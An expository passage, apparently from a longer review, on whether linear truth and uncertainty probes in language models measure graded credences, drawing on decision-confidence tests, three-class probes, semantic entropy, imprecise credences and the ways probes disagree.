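
It is also unclear how much of the mechanism exists in large models. Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts in one respect, giving the right answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. But in Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation between true and false. Instead, the separation built up gradually over many layers.

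### More than one dimension

Truth appears to occupy more than one dimension in language models, which complicates using a single scale for confidence. *Truth is Universal* found a general truth direction and a second direction along which true and false statements swap positions if they contain a negation. Schouten and Bloem replicated this in Llama 2 with statements about cities. They found one direction for whether the sentence is true, another for whether the claim without its negation is true, and a third for whether the sentence contains a negation.

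This structure can distort scores even when a probe makes no mistakes. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is the same for the claim without "not". A probe with weights of 1 and 0.5 on these numbers classifies every sentence correctly. "Paris is in France" gets log-odds of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. "Paris is not in Italy" gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a score of 0.62, because "Paris is in Italy" is false. The model could be equally sure of both sentences. If the weights were 0.5 and 1, the second sentence would score 0.38 and the probe would classify it as false.

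In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) observed an extreme version of this reversal in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. The general truth direction reached 0.95 on the negated statements.

Using the general direction would solve the problem if it represented the same thing for every subject, but it might be a combination of other features. Bürger accepted this possibility in a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, since nobody can test every kind of statement. Such a combination could still separate true statements from false ones, but by a distance that varied between subjects.

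Vicidomini also tested how much of the information about truth lies along one direction. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. The table compares this direction with a linear probe that can use the whole activation, in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

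| Statements | AUROC of the single direction | AUROC of the full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 250 pairs, obscure facts mixed with common misconceptions | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The single direction separates true from false statements better when the facts are well known than when they are obscure, so on average it reflects what the model knows. This doesn't show that distance along it tracks confidence in individual statements, because the obscure facts also cover more varied subjects. Variety seems to matter a lot, since the single direction does much worse than the full probe on the mixed set.

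Vicidomini argues that the gap between the two methods shrinks as a model knows more. The results for 14 small models only partly support this. The model that could complete more of the facts had the smaller gap in the Llama 3.2 pair, but the larger gap in the Gemma and Granite pairs.

The choice of token also affects how many dimensions truth seems to have. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, so that the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, the average gap fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The single direction was then partly detecting the word itself.

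*Correctness Is a Direction* finds that the directions for correct answers on two exams and a test of misconceptions are nearly perpendicular to one another in two of three small models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles such results with the evidence for a general direction. It finds some directions that work across all the kinds of truth it tests, some that work for only a subset, and some that are specific to one. Probes often transfer poorly from one kind to another, but a probe trained on all of them together performs well.

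A probe that performs well on every subject may still not score them on a common scale. Suppose truth moves activations along one direction for geography and another for arithmetic, and the cosine between the probe's direction and the subject's direction is 0.9 for geography and 0.3 for arithmetic. A movement of the same size along each subject's direction then changes the probe's log-odds three times as much for geography. If the model were equally confident of a geography statement and an arithmetic statement, the probe could score the first 0.94 and the second 0.71. Scores could still rank statements correctly within each subject, but comparing them across subjects would be misleading.

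### Statistical decision confidence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they ask whether a neuron's activity measures an animal's confidence. One of their tools is statistical decision confidence, which defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the internal evidence behind it. An experimenter sets the strength of the evidence, $\Delta$, for example by making one of two patterns higher in contrast. The animal's internal evidence is

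$$d=\Delta+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise. The sign of $d$ determines the choice, and confidence, $P(\text{correct}\mid d)$, rises with the size of $d$. If a signal measures $d$, it should show four signatures:

- As the evidence for an option gets stronger, the animal chooses it more often.
- The average signal rises with the evidence for that option.
- Among trials with equally strong evidence, choices with a larger signal, in either direction, are more often correct.
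- As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the signal increases on correct trials and decreases on errors.

The last signature is the crossed pattern, or folded X. Strong evidence usually puts $d$ far onto the correct side of the boundary. An error then requires enough noise to push $d$ across, and noise that large rarely pushes $d$ much further. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are as follows.

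| Strength of evidence | Share correct | Average size of $d$ when correct | Average size of $d$ on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The pattern is useful because not every signal that predicts correctness shows it. Suppose a model stored only a verdict of "true" or "false", which was sometimes wrong, and the signal was always 3 for "true" and −3 for "false". The size of the signal would then be 3 on both correct trials and errors.

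### The test on language models

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for these signatures in four models that process both images and text. They used the difference between the logits of the two possible answers as the signal. A logit is the number a model computes for each token before converting these numbers into probabilities.

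In three visual tasks, the models judged which of two patterns had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. A model gives the same logits every time it processes the same image, so the researchers made many images with equally strong evidence but different irrelevant details. In a fourth task, two of the models judged which of two cities had more people. The strength of the evidence was the logarithm of the population ratio, and differences between city pairs served as the noise.

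The table shows how the size of the logit difference changed as the evidence got stronger. The units vary between tasks and models, so only the signs of the changes can be compared across them.

| Model | Task | Slope on correct trials | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | City populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
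| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | +48.74 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Shape | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | City populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | +13.84 | −19.10 |

The crossed pattern appeared everywhere except in Gemma 3's contrast judgements, where the slope on errors was flat. The city results are the most relevant to truth probes because the evidence came from memory. Qwen was right on only 62% of pairs, and the population ratio predicted its individual choices poorly. But among pairs with similar ratios, its answer was still more likely to be right when the logit difference was larger.

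The full pattern disappeared in a harder visual task. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 blurred scenes and asked whether two groups of objects were equal in number or whether a certain object was present. As the images became clearer, the logit difference grew on correct trials, with slopes between +0.35 and +1.22. It showed no clear decline on errors, where the slopes were between −0.09 and +0.14. After accounting for blur, the logit difference still helped predict which answers were right.

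Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as evidence against a measure of confidence. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so they had no model of how it should affect the internal evidence. This is reasonable, but it limits the test to tasks where researchers can say which answer the evidence favours and how strongly.

Even with the full pattern, the signal could be the probability of being correct or just the raw strength of the evidence, since both put the trials in the same order. To distinguish them, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. The pattern therefore supports ranking trials by confidence, but not reading a particular value as a probability of 0.8.

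The pattern also doesn't establish that the model is using the evidence the experimenter intended. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a model that can't tell whether an item is familiar from the experiment or from its training. Similarly, if a model simply chose the more famous city, and fame followed population apart from random variation, its choices could produce the same crossed pattern.

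### Running the test on a truth probe

To run this test on a probe's score, a researcher could write statements such as "Lagos has a larger population than Nairobi" for thousands of pairs of cities. She would use a probe trained on other subjects. She would record the log-odds instead of the score itself, because scores bunch up near 0 and 1.

She should write each pair in four forms: "A is larger than B", "B is larger than A", and the negation of each. She would then reverse the sign of the log-odds for the two forms that say B is larger, and average all four. This cancels any general shift towards "true" and the effect of negation in the two-number example above. Scaling activations to the same length and comparing pairs of equally famous cities would control for activation length and fame, which the distance might reflect instead of confidence.

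If the direction is graded, the average log-odds should rise with the population ratio. Among pairs with similar ratios, those with log-odds further from zero should more often be on the correct side. As the ratio increases, the distance from zero should grow for pairs on the correct side and shrink for pairs on the wrong side.

Keeling and Street raise the possibility that a model sorts statements into "true", "false" and "no idea", and averages alone couldn't rule this out. At large ratios, most of such a model's errors could come from guesses in the "no idea" group, so the average distance on errors would fall there too. The researcher should therefore also plot the individual log-odds for pairs with similar ratios. Three separate clusters would suggest three categories, while a continuous spread would fit graded confidence better.

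A probe could also pass this test as an observer's estimate, by combining information about population that the model itself doesn't use. A researcher can check for this by asking the model which city is larger and defining errors by the model's answers instead of the probe's. She would then measure how strongly the probe's log-odds support the model's answer. Suppose the model wrongly chooses the smaller city when the other is eight times as large. If the probe measures the evidence behind the model's choice, it should still support the wrong answer, but only weakly. If it uses information that the model doesn't, it should often favour the right answer, and more strongly as the ratio between the populations grows.

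## Uncertainty represented separately from truth

If a truth direction is graded, statements that the model can't judge should lie near the boundary between true and false and score about 0.5. But a score of 0.5 can have other causes.

| Cause of the score | Example |
|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | "The Nile is longer than the Amazon" (published measurements disagree) |
| No evidence | "The city of Staakess is in Marbate" (both names are inventions) |
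| Ambiguity | "The capital of Georgia is Atlanta" (true of the US state, false of the country) |
| Chance | "The next toss of this fair coin will land heads" |
| A failed probe | "Paris is in France", scored by a probe that has learned nothing |

More measurements might settle the question about the rivers, and one trustworthy report could settle the question about Staakess. Someone who asks about Georgia has to explain which Georgia she means. Nothing she could learn before the coin toss would help her predict the result.

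Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, since no extra training data would let a model improve on 50%. Now suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely. The probability of heads is again 0.5, but a glance at the coin would settle the matter. A standard formula separates the two cases:

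$$H(Y)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big]+I(Y;\theta)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0 when the outcome is certain. $\theta$ is the unknown fact, here the type of coin. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew $\theta$, and the second is the uncertainty that learning $\theta$ would remove. The fair coin's 1 bit is all aleatoric and the trick coin's is all epistemic, but a truth probe should return 0.5 for both.

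*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the division also depends on what information counts as available. A classifier's uncertainty is aleatoric if two classes overlap on the only feature it receives, but the same uncertainty becomes epistemic if a second feature would separate them.

### Probable, unknown or likely to be right

A model could represent that a statement is probable, that it is uncertain whether the statement is true, or that its own answer is likely to be right. Suppose a coin lands heads 20% of the time. A model with this information should have a credence of 0.2 in heads on the next toss, and it is uncertain how that toss will land. If it has to predict the toss, it should answer "tails" with 80% confidence.

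Some neuroscientists mark part of this difference by reserving "confidence" for the probability that a choice is correct. They use "certainty" for the other probabilities that a brain represents, such as those of the different directions a driver might be heading. With more than two options, certainty contains more information than confidence does. Suppose a model gives Uzbekistan a probability of 0.4 as Tashkent's country, and answers "Uzbekistan". Its confidence is 0.4 whether it gives Kazakhstan and two other countries 0.2 each, or gives Kazakhstan 0.35 and Kyrgyzstan 0.25. If Kazakhstan is then ruled out, the probability of Uzbekistan should rise to 0.50 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

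A truth probe is meant to measure a model's certainty about a statement, and a correctness probe is meant to measure its confidence in an answer. Neither has a separate output for "I don't know".

### A probe with three classes

sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning, has such an output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, designed it because they reject three common assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, that labels based on the facts also describe what a model knows, and that the last token contains the whole signal. On their definition, a statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and otherwise neither.

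Their training statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class they invented names such as Staakess, about which no model could have learned anything. Training then has three stages, shown here for the probe that detects true statements:

1. Each statement becomes a bag of token activations with a single label. A support vector machine looks for a boundary with at least one token from each true statement on one side and all tokens from other statements on the other.
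2. The method picks out the highest-scoring tokens in the true statements, but only from the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can qualify, because the words before it don't yet claim anything. All other tokens become negative examples.
3. A second support vector machine learns to separate the chosen tokens from the rest, ignoring which statement each came from.

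Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for "false" and "neither", then rescale the three outputs to $z_k$ and turn them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here are two invented cases in which the outputs for "true" and "false" are equal.

| Case | Rescaled outputs (true, false, neither) | P(true) | P(false) | P(neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 1, 1, −1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
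| No evidence | −1, −1, 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

A probe that had to choose between "true" and "false" would return 0.5 for both.

The last step is conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of labels. In a simple version, a researcher finds the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of each statement in a held-out sample. If that probability is at least 0.3 for 90% of the statements, she includes every label that scores 0.3 or more on a new statement. The conflicting case then gets the set {true, false}, and the other case gets {neither}. About 90% of the sets contain the correct label, as long as the new statements come from the same source as the held-out ones.

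This guarantee covers only the researchers' labels, which can differ from what the model knows. One of the false statements places the city of Dharān in Ecuador. This should count as "neither" for a model that had never encountered Dharān, but the training label is "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the use of facts as a proxy for what a model knows, but their method still relies on that proxy for real cities, medicines and words. The observer argument therefore applies to sAwMIL too, even though some researchers have since treated sAwMIL's scores as belief probabilities.

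Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-class probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false, even when conformal prediction let them abstain. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to overuse one answer. An ordinary three-class support vector machine on the last token did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to new subjects.

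They also tested whether the probes' directions affect what a model writes. They steered the activation just before the end of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the log-probability of the right ending than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.41 for the classifier from *Truth is Universal* and 0.16 for the difference of means. The test didn't include the "neither" direction, so it doesn't show whether models use that signal.

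Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, because the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites. But a symmetric encoding could also produce this result. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The direction that best separates the true statements from the other two groups is (1, −1). For the false statements it is (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first. If the invented statements lay at (0, 0) instead, the two directions would be exact opposites. The result is therefore better evidence that invented statements lie off the line between true and false than that the encoding is asymmetric.

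Even that may partly reflect the invented names. A probe can learn to recognise strange words without detecting any lack of knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their stand-ins need further validation. *Does It Know?*, an earlier paper from 2023, avoids invented names by using real and falsified news events with dates. A model can't know about events after its training data end, although the names involved may be familiar. The paper extends contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, to sort statements into true, false and uncertain. Dropping the uncertain ones improved accuracy on the rest. But this probe, too, might miss the lack of knowledge and learn only that a date is recent.

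### Uncertainty in the model's own answers

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when researchers ask the same question repeatedly. They group answers with the same meaning and compute

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose a model answers "Uzbekistan" four times, "It's in Uzbekistan" four times and "Kazakhstan" twice. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. If the two wordings for Uzbekistan counted as different answers, it would be 1.05.

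Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict from one activation whether semantic entropy is high or low. The probes worked in the middle and later layers, even at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Probes trained on the accuracy of answers were better at detecting mistakes on familiar data, but the entropy probes did better on new tasks. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) also recovered semantic entropy from activations, with better results in later layers.

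The labels for these probes are computed from the model's own answers, without checking whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer, Kazakhstan, ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero. For someone looking for credences, it is an advantage that such probes measure uncertainty rather than correctness, because a confident mistake should register as confident, although *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) calls this a limitation.

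However, entropy doesn't show which answer the model favours. Eight answers of "Kazakhstan" and two of "Uzbekistan" also give 0.50. Entropy depends on the sampling temperature too. Because the training labels are only "high" and "low", a probe score of 0.8 estimates the probability that the entropy is above a cut-off, not how uncertain the model is.

A model can also become less certain in its output without changing its preferred answer. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described entropy neurons in the final layer of several language models. These neurons add vectors to the residual stream that make the activation longer but have almost no direct effect on the logits. The final normalisation step then divides by this greater length, which shrinks the gaps between logits, as a higher sampling temperature would. A truth probe on an earlier layer would return the same score whether or not these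 neurons were active.

### Whether the directions are distinct

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty with correctness using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, and counted a model as confident when its entropy over the options was in the lowest quarter and as uncertain when it was in the highest quarter.

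Uncertainty features were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and incorrectness features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 only the incorrectness test and 102 both.

Patel and colleagues then set features to zero to see whether the models used them. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. But when they removed 137 incorrectness features one at a time, 68% of the removals had almost no effect on accuracy. This fits the observer argument, since the activations seem to contain information about mistakes, and the model doesn't seem to use it.

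Removing 55 of the features that passed both tests cut Llama's average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, while accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Uncertainty can therefore change a lot with little change in accuracy.

The three categories are less clear-cut than these results suggest. When Patel and colleagues split questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in their category. Most of the others passed both tests. Patel and colleagues reply that they ran the removal test on the clearest cases. But their way of choosing features may also have favoured inactive ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that a feature's correlation with behaviour doesn't in general determine the effect of changing that feature. In one of its examples, removing the top-ranked feature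 barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, report that a model has several nearly perpendicular uncertainty directions. They trained a separate probe on each of many datasets to predict whether the model's answers were right. These are therefore correctness probes, and they count a confident mistake as uncertainty. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were 58% to 76% accurate on their own datasets and often close to chance on others, although the mathematics probes transferred well to one another's datasets.

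*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Braun and colleagues compared activations from pairs of prompts that differed in one of these respects but never named it. The resulting direction for conflicting evidence promoted words such as "controversial", and the one for incompleteness promoted "cannot" and "unable". This suggests that models represent some of the reasons for a score of 0.5 differently. The four directions in the final method are weaker evidence, because Braun and colleagues built them from lists of words and then made them perpendicular. Steering along them could still make a model hesitate over simple questions.

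The most direct evidence concerns ambiguity. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) finds that clear and ambiguous versions of medical questions are linearly separable in a model's activations. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) subtracted the average activation for clarified sentences from the average for the ambiguous originals. Steering along the resulting direction changed models' judgements of whether a sentence was ambiguous, slightly more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. With enough steering, a model called a question about the current Dalai Lama slightly ambiguous because many people have held the title.

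### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think that no single number can describe a person's attitude to a statement like "Staakess is in Marbate". They represent it with an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, but her credence that Staakess is in Marbate might be the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The ends of this range are her lower and upper probabilities.

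An imprecise credence should affect her choices. If her credence in heads is exactly 0.5, she should buy a ticket that pays one dollar on heads at any price under 50 cents, and sell one at any price over 50 cents. For a ticket on Staakess, she could reasonably refuse both to buy and to sell at any price between 10 and 90 cents. If a model declined both sides of a bet, that would be some evidence that its credence is imprecise, although risk aversion could have the same effect.

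A three-class output can represent this difference if we treat the probability of "neither" as support the model gives to neither side. The lower probability of a statement is then P(true), and the upper probability is P(true) + P(neither). In the table above, the range is 0.47 to 0.53 for conflicting evidence and 0.11 to 0.89 for no evidence. This reading also explains why support for a statement and for its negation need not add up to 1, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad claim. Precise credences must add up to 1, but the two lower probabilities in the no-evidence case add up to only 0.21. However, sAwMIL's training doesn't guarantee that its scores can be read this way. A score of 0.79 for "neither" could just mean that 79% of similar activations came from statements with invented names.

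Another way to get an interval is to fine-tune one model in several ways and take the lowest and highest probability that the versions give each answer, as in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026). If one version gives an answer 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.5, just as if both had given it 0.5, but the interval shows that they disagree. The paper's system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Suppose three versions give Uzbekistan 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and Kazakhstan 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The system answers "Uzbekistan", because 0.6 is above 0.3. If the first version instead gave Uzbekistan 0.4 and Kazakhstan 0.5, the system would return both, because 0.4 is below 0.5.

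On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the information in the prompt, the share of single answers fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. The intervals are useful for deciding when to answer, but they measure disagreement among versions of a model rather than one model's internal state. Adding another version can widen an interval but never narrow it, so its width depends partly on how many versions the researchers train.

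Imprecise credences can also prevent learning. Suppose someone represents complete ignorance about a statement with a credence that covers every number between 0 and 1, and then receives a report that is twice as likely if the statement is true. Conditionalization doubles the odds for every number in the set, but the updated numbers still fill the whole range, so this person could never learn from such reports. Narrower sets avoid the problem, as when a range of 0.1 to 0.9 becomes about 0.18 to 0.95.

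Defenders of precise credences can explain the difference between chance and ignorance without using sets of credences. The credence in heads on the first toss should be 0.5 both for a fair coin and for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. After ten heads in a row, it should still be 0.5 for the fair coin but 11/12, or about 0.92, for the other. On this view, a score of 0.5 is correct for both coins before any tosses, and the coins differ in how the credence should change with evidence. A researcher could test for that difference with an ordinary truth probe by adding the ten results to the prompt and again scoring the statement that the next toss will land heads.

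## Different numbers from different probes, layers and prompts

A researcher can train many truth probes on the same model. She can use logistic regression or the difference of means, take activations from any of dozens of layers, and word the prompt in many ways. Each choice can change a statement's score. If the model has a single credence in that statement, she needs to know which differences matter and which score, if any, to trust.

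### Changes of scale and changes of order

Here are four statements with scores from three imaginary probes.

| Statement | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| Tashkent is in Uzbekistan | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Nukus is in Uzbekistan | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Lagos is in Kenya | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Probe B's log-odds are twice probe A's. All four scores differ, but a single rule converts A's scores into B's, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Differences in regularisation or in the share of true training statements often have this kind of effect.

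Probes A and B could therefore measure the same credences, but a researcher can't read both sets of scores as probabilities. Suppose the model gains one point for a right answer, loses nine for a wrong one and gets zero for not answering, so it should answer only if its credence is above 0.9. Probe B's score of 0.94 then predicts that the model will name Tashkent's country, while probe A's 0.80 predicts that it won't answer. If the researcher converts the threshold from 0.9 on A's scale to 0.988 on B's, both scores predict that it won't answer.

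Probe C returns the same four numbers as probe A, but with the numbers for Tashkent and Nukus swapped. If a mistake loses three points, the threshold for answering is 0.75. Probe A then predicts that the model will answer about Tashkent but not about Nukus, and probe C predicts the opposite. No conversion that preserves the order of the scores can make the two probes agree, so at most one of them gives the model's credences.

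### Zynda's argument

Philosophers know a version of this problem from human credences. Savage's theorem finds a unique credence function behind a person's preferences, but only if she maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, dropped that assumption. Suppose we replace her probabilities $p$ with

$$b(E)=9p(E)+1$$

Certainty is now 10 and impossibility is 1. The numbers for a statement and its negation add up to 11, which breaks the laws of probability even if we allow for the new maximum. But these numbers predict exactly the same choices if we also change the decision rule, so that she subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying by the utility:

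$$\sum_E \big(b(E)-1\big)\,u(E)=9\sum_E p(E)\,u(E)$$

For example, in the earlier game where a mistake loses two points, answering is worth 0.4 points to her if her credence is 0.8. On the new scale, her numbers are 8.2 and 2.8, and answering is worth 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6 under the new rule, nine times as much. Silence is worth 0 under both rules, so she answers either way.

Zynda concluded that a person whose preferences fit a probability function doesn't necessarily have probabilities as her degrees of belief. One response is to count as real only what all the functions that fit her preferences have in common. Zynda argued that this leaves only which claims she is more confident in than others. On that view, there would be no fact about whether the model's credence is 0.80 or 0.94.

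The philosopher Alan Hájek gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply, that Kolmogorov's axioms define probability and $9p+1$ violates them, so it can't represent the credences of someone who obeys the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on Edward Elliott's website, objects that credences are psychological states, which numbers only describe, and that Hájek's reply assumes there is only one correct way to put numbers on them.

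The draft compares credences to lengths. Rods of 2 and 3 metres measure 5 metres when laid end to end. If we describe a rod of $m$ metres by the number $10^m$, the same rods measure 100 and 1,000 separately and 100,000 together. We would then have to multiply these numbers instead of adding them, and rewrite every physical law that involves length, but the rods would be the same. Similarly, $9p+1$ can describe the same credences as $p$ if the decision rule changes to match.

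If this is right, credences can be real causes of behaviour even though no single scale for them is the correct one. A model with a credence of 0.8 could store the log-odds, 1.39, instead of 0.8, as long as the rest of its computation treats 1.39 as log-odds.

According to the draft, a function $p$ can fit a person's choices without being her credences. Her credences could differ from $p$ while an unusual attitude to risk exactly compensates for the difference. They might put every proposition in the same order as $p$, but her psychology would still differ from that of someone whose credences were $p$. So if two probes rank all statements in the same order but give them different scores, the difference may still reflect something real.

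Choices can even fail to show which of two claims someone is more confident in. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $2 if it doesn't. Her credence in rain could be 2/3, with a dollar worth the same to her either way. It could also be 1/2, with a dollar worth twice as much when it rains because she needs a taxi. Similarly, a model that answers a question about Tashkent but not one about Nukus could be more confident about Tashkent, or it could give less weight to mistakes about Tashkent. Someone who thinks credences are only a way of summarising choices would see no difference between these explanations. For a realist, they describe different states of mind, and evidence from inside the model might help decide between them.

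### Properties that coincide with truth

Probes may also disagree because they detect different properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that could be mistaken for truth in the usual training data, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". These properties are hard to separate from truth because researchers need statements that the model is in a position to know and that they can label with confidence. This excludes vague claims, such as "France is hexagonal", and disputed claims about the effects of a minimum wage.

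| Statement | True | Widely believed | True and easily checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Kenya | no | no | no |
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | no | yes | no |
| The Milky Way has an even number of stars (suppose it does) | yes | no | no |

A probe for any of these three properties would classify the two statements about Paris correctly. Researchers can detect a probe for widespread belief by adding misconceptions, such as the one about goldfish, to the data. They could use the statement about stars to detect a probe for easily checked truths, but nobody knows whether that statement is true. Researchers who train and test only on statements they have checked can't fully tell whether a probe tracks truth or only truth that someone can check.

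Consistency constraints need no labels, so researchers can apply them to the statement about stars too. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that the constraints in contrast-consistent search (CCS) allow any yes-or-no property of a question. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe returns $h$ when the question is followed by "Yes" and $1-h$ when it is followed by "No". Its loss is

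$$\big(h+(1-h)-1\big)^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0$$

This is the lowest possible loss, and it is the same if $h$ records the right answer, the popular answer, or whether the number of letters in the question is even or odd.

Stricter constraints would rule out some rivals. A probe that returned 1 for everything true and easily checked, and 0 for everything else, would give 0 to both "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd", though the two scores should add up to 1. But a probe that tracked the opinions of a perfectly consistent person would satisfy any constraint drawn from the laws of probability. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that even improved label-free methods will confuse a model's own knowledge with its representation of what somebody else believes.

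Their theorem proves only that such probes exist, so they also tested which probes training produces. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The label-free probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly.

In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described a character called Alice who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answers about companies instead of the right ones. All the CCS probes had the same training data, layer and loss, and differed only in their random starting weights.

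Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the confusion with random words and with Alice is mainly a problem for label-free methods. Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

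### How much probes disagree

Most studies report each probe's accuracy rather than comparing probes statement by statement, and accuracies give only a rough idea of how often two probes disagree. Liu and colleagues trained two probes for TruthfulQA, a logistic probe that was 82% accurate and a difference-of-means probe that was 77% accurate. The two must have classified at least 5% of the statements differently, and could have differed on as many as 41% if they never made the same mistake. On eight other datasets, their average accuracies were 54% and 51%, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from 4% to 95% of the statements.

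Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes on different layers of the same model can disagree. They trained probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer Llama model. On statements about capitals, the probes for layers 52 and 60 were both about 97% accurate, so they disagreed on at most about 6% of the statements. This test was easy because the training data included similar statements about cities. On negated statements about companies, the accuracies were 43.1% and 55.5%, so the two probes disagreed on at least 12% of the statements. Reversing the layer 52 probe's verdicts would have made them 56.9% accurate, which is better than the layer 60 probe.

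Scores from CCS probes differed even more between layers. Affirmative sentences scored 0.97 on average at layer 60 but 0.39 at layer 52. Reversing the scores at layer 52, as CCS allows, would raise the average only to 0.61.

Agreement between probes isn't proof of success either. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a method that ignores consistency and uses the direction along which activations vary most. The two methods agreed more often than we would expect if their mistakes were independent. Two probes with 80% accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of statements. Higher agreement means that the probes share mistakes, as they would if both had found the same rival property.

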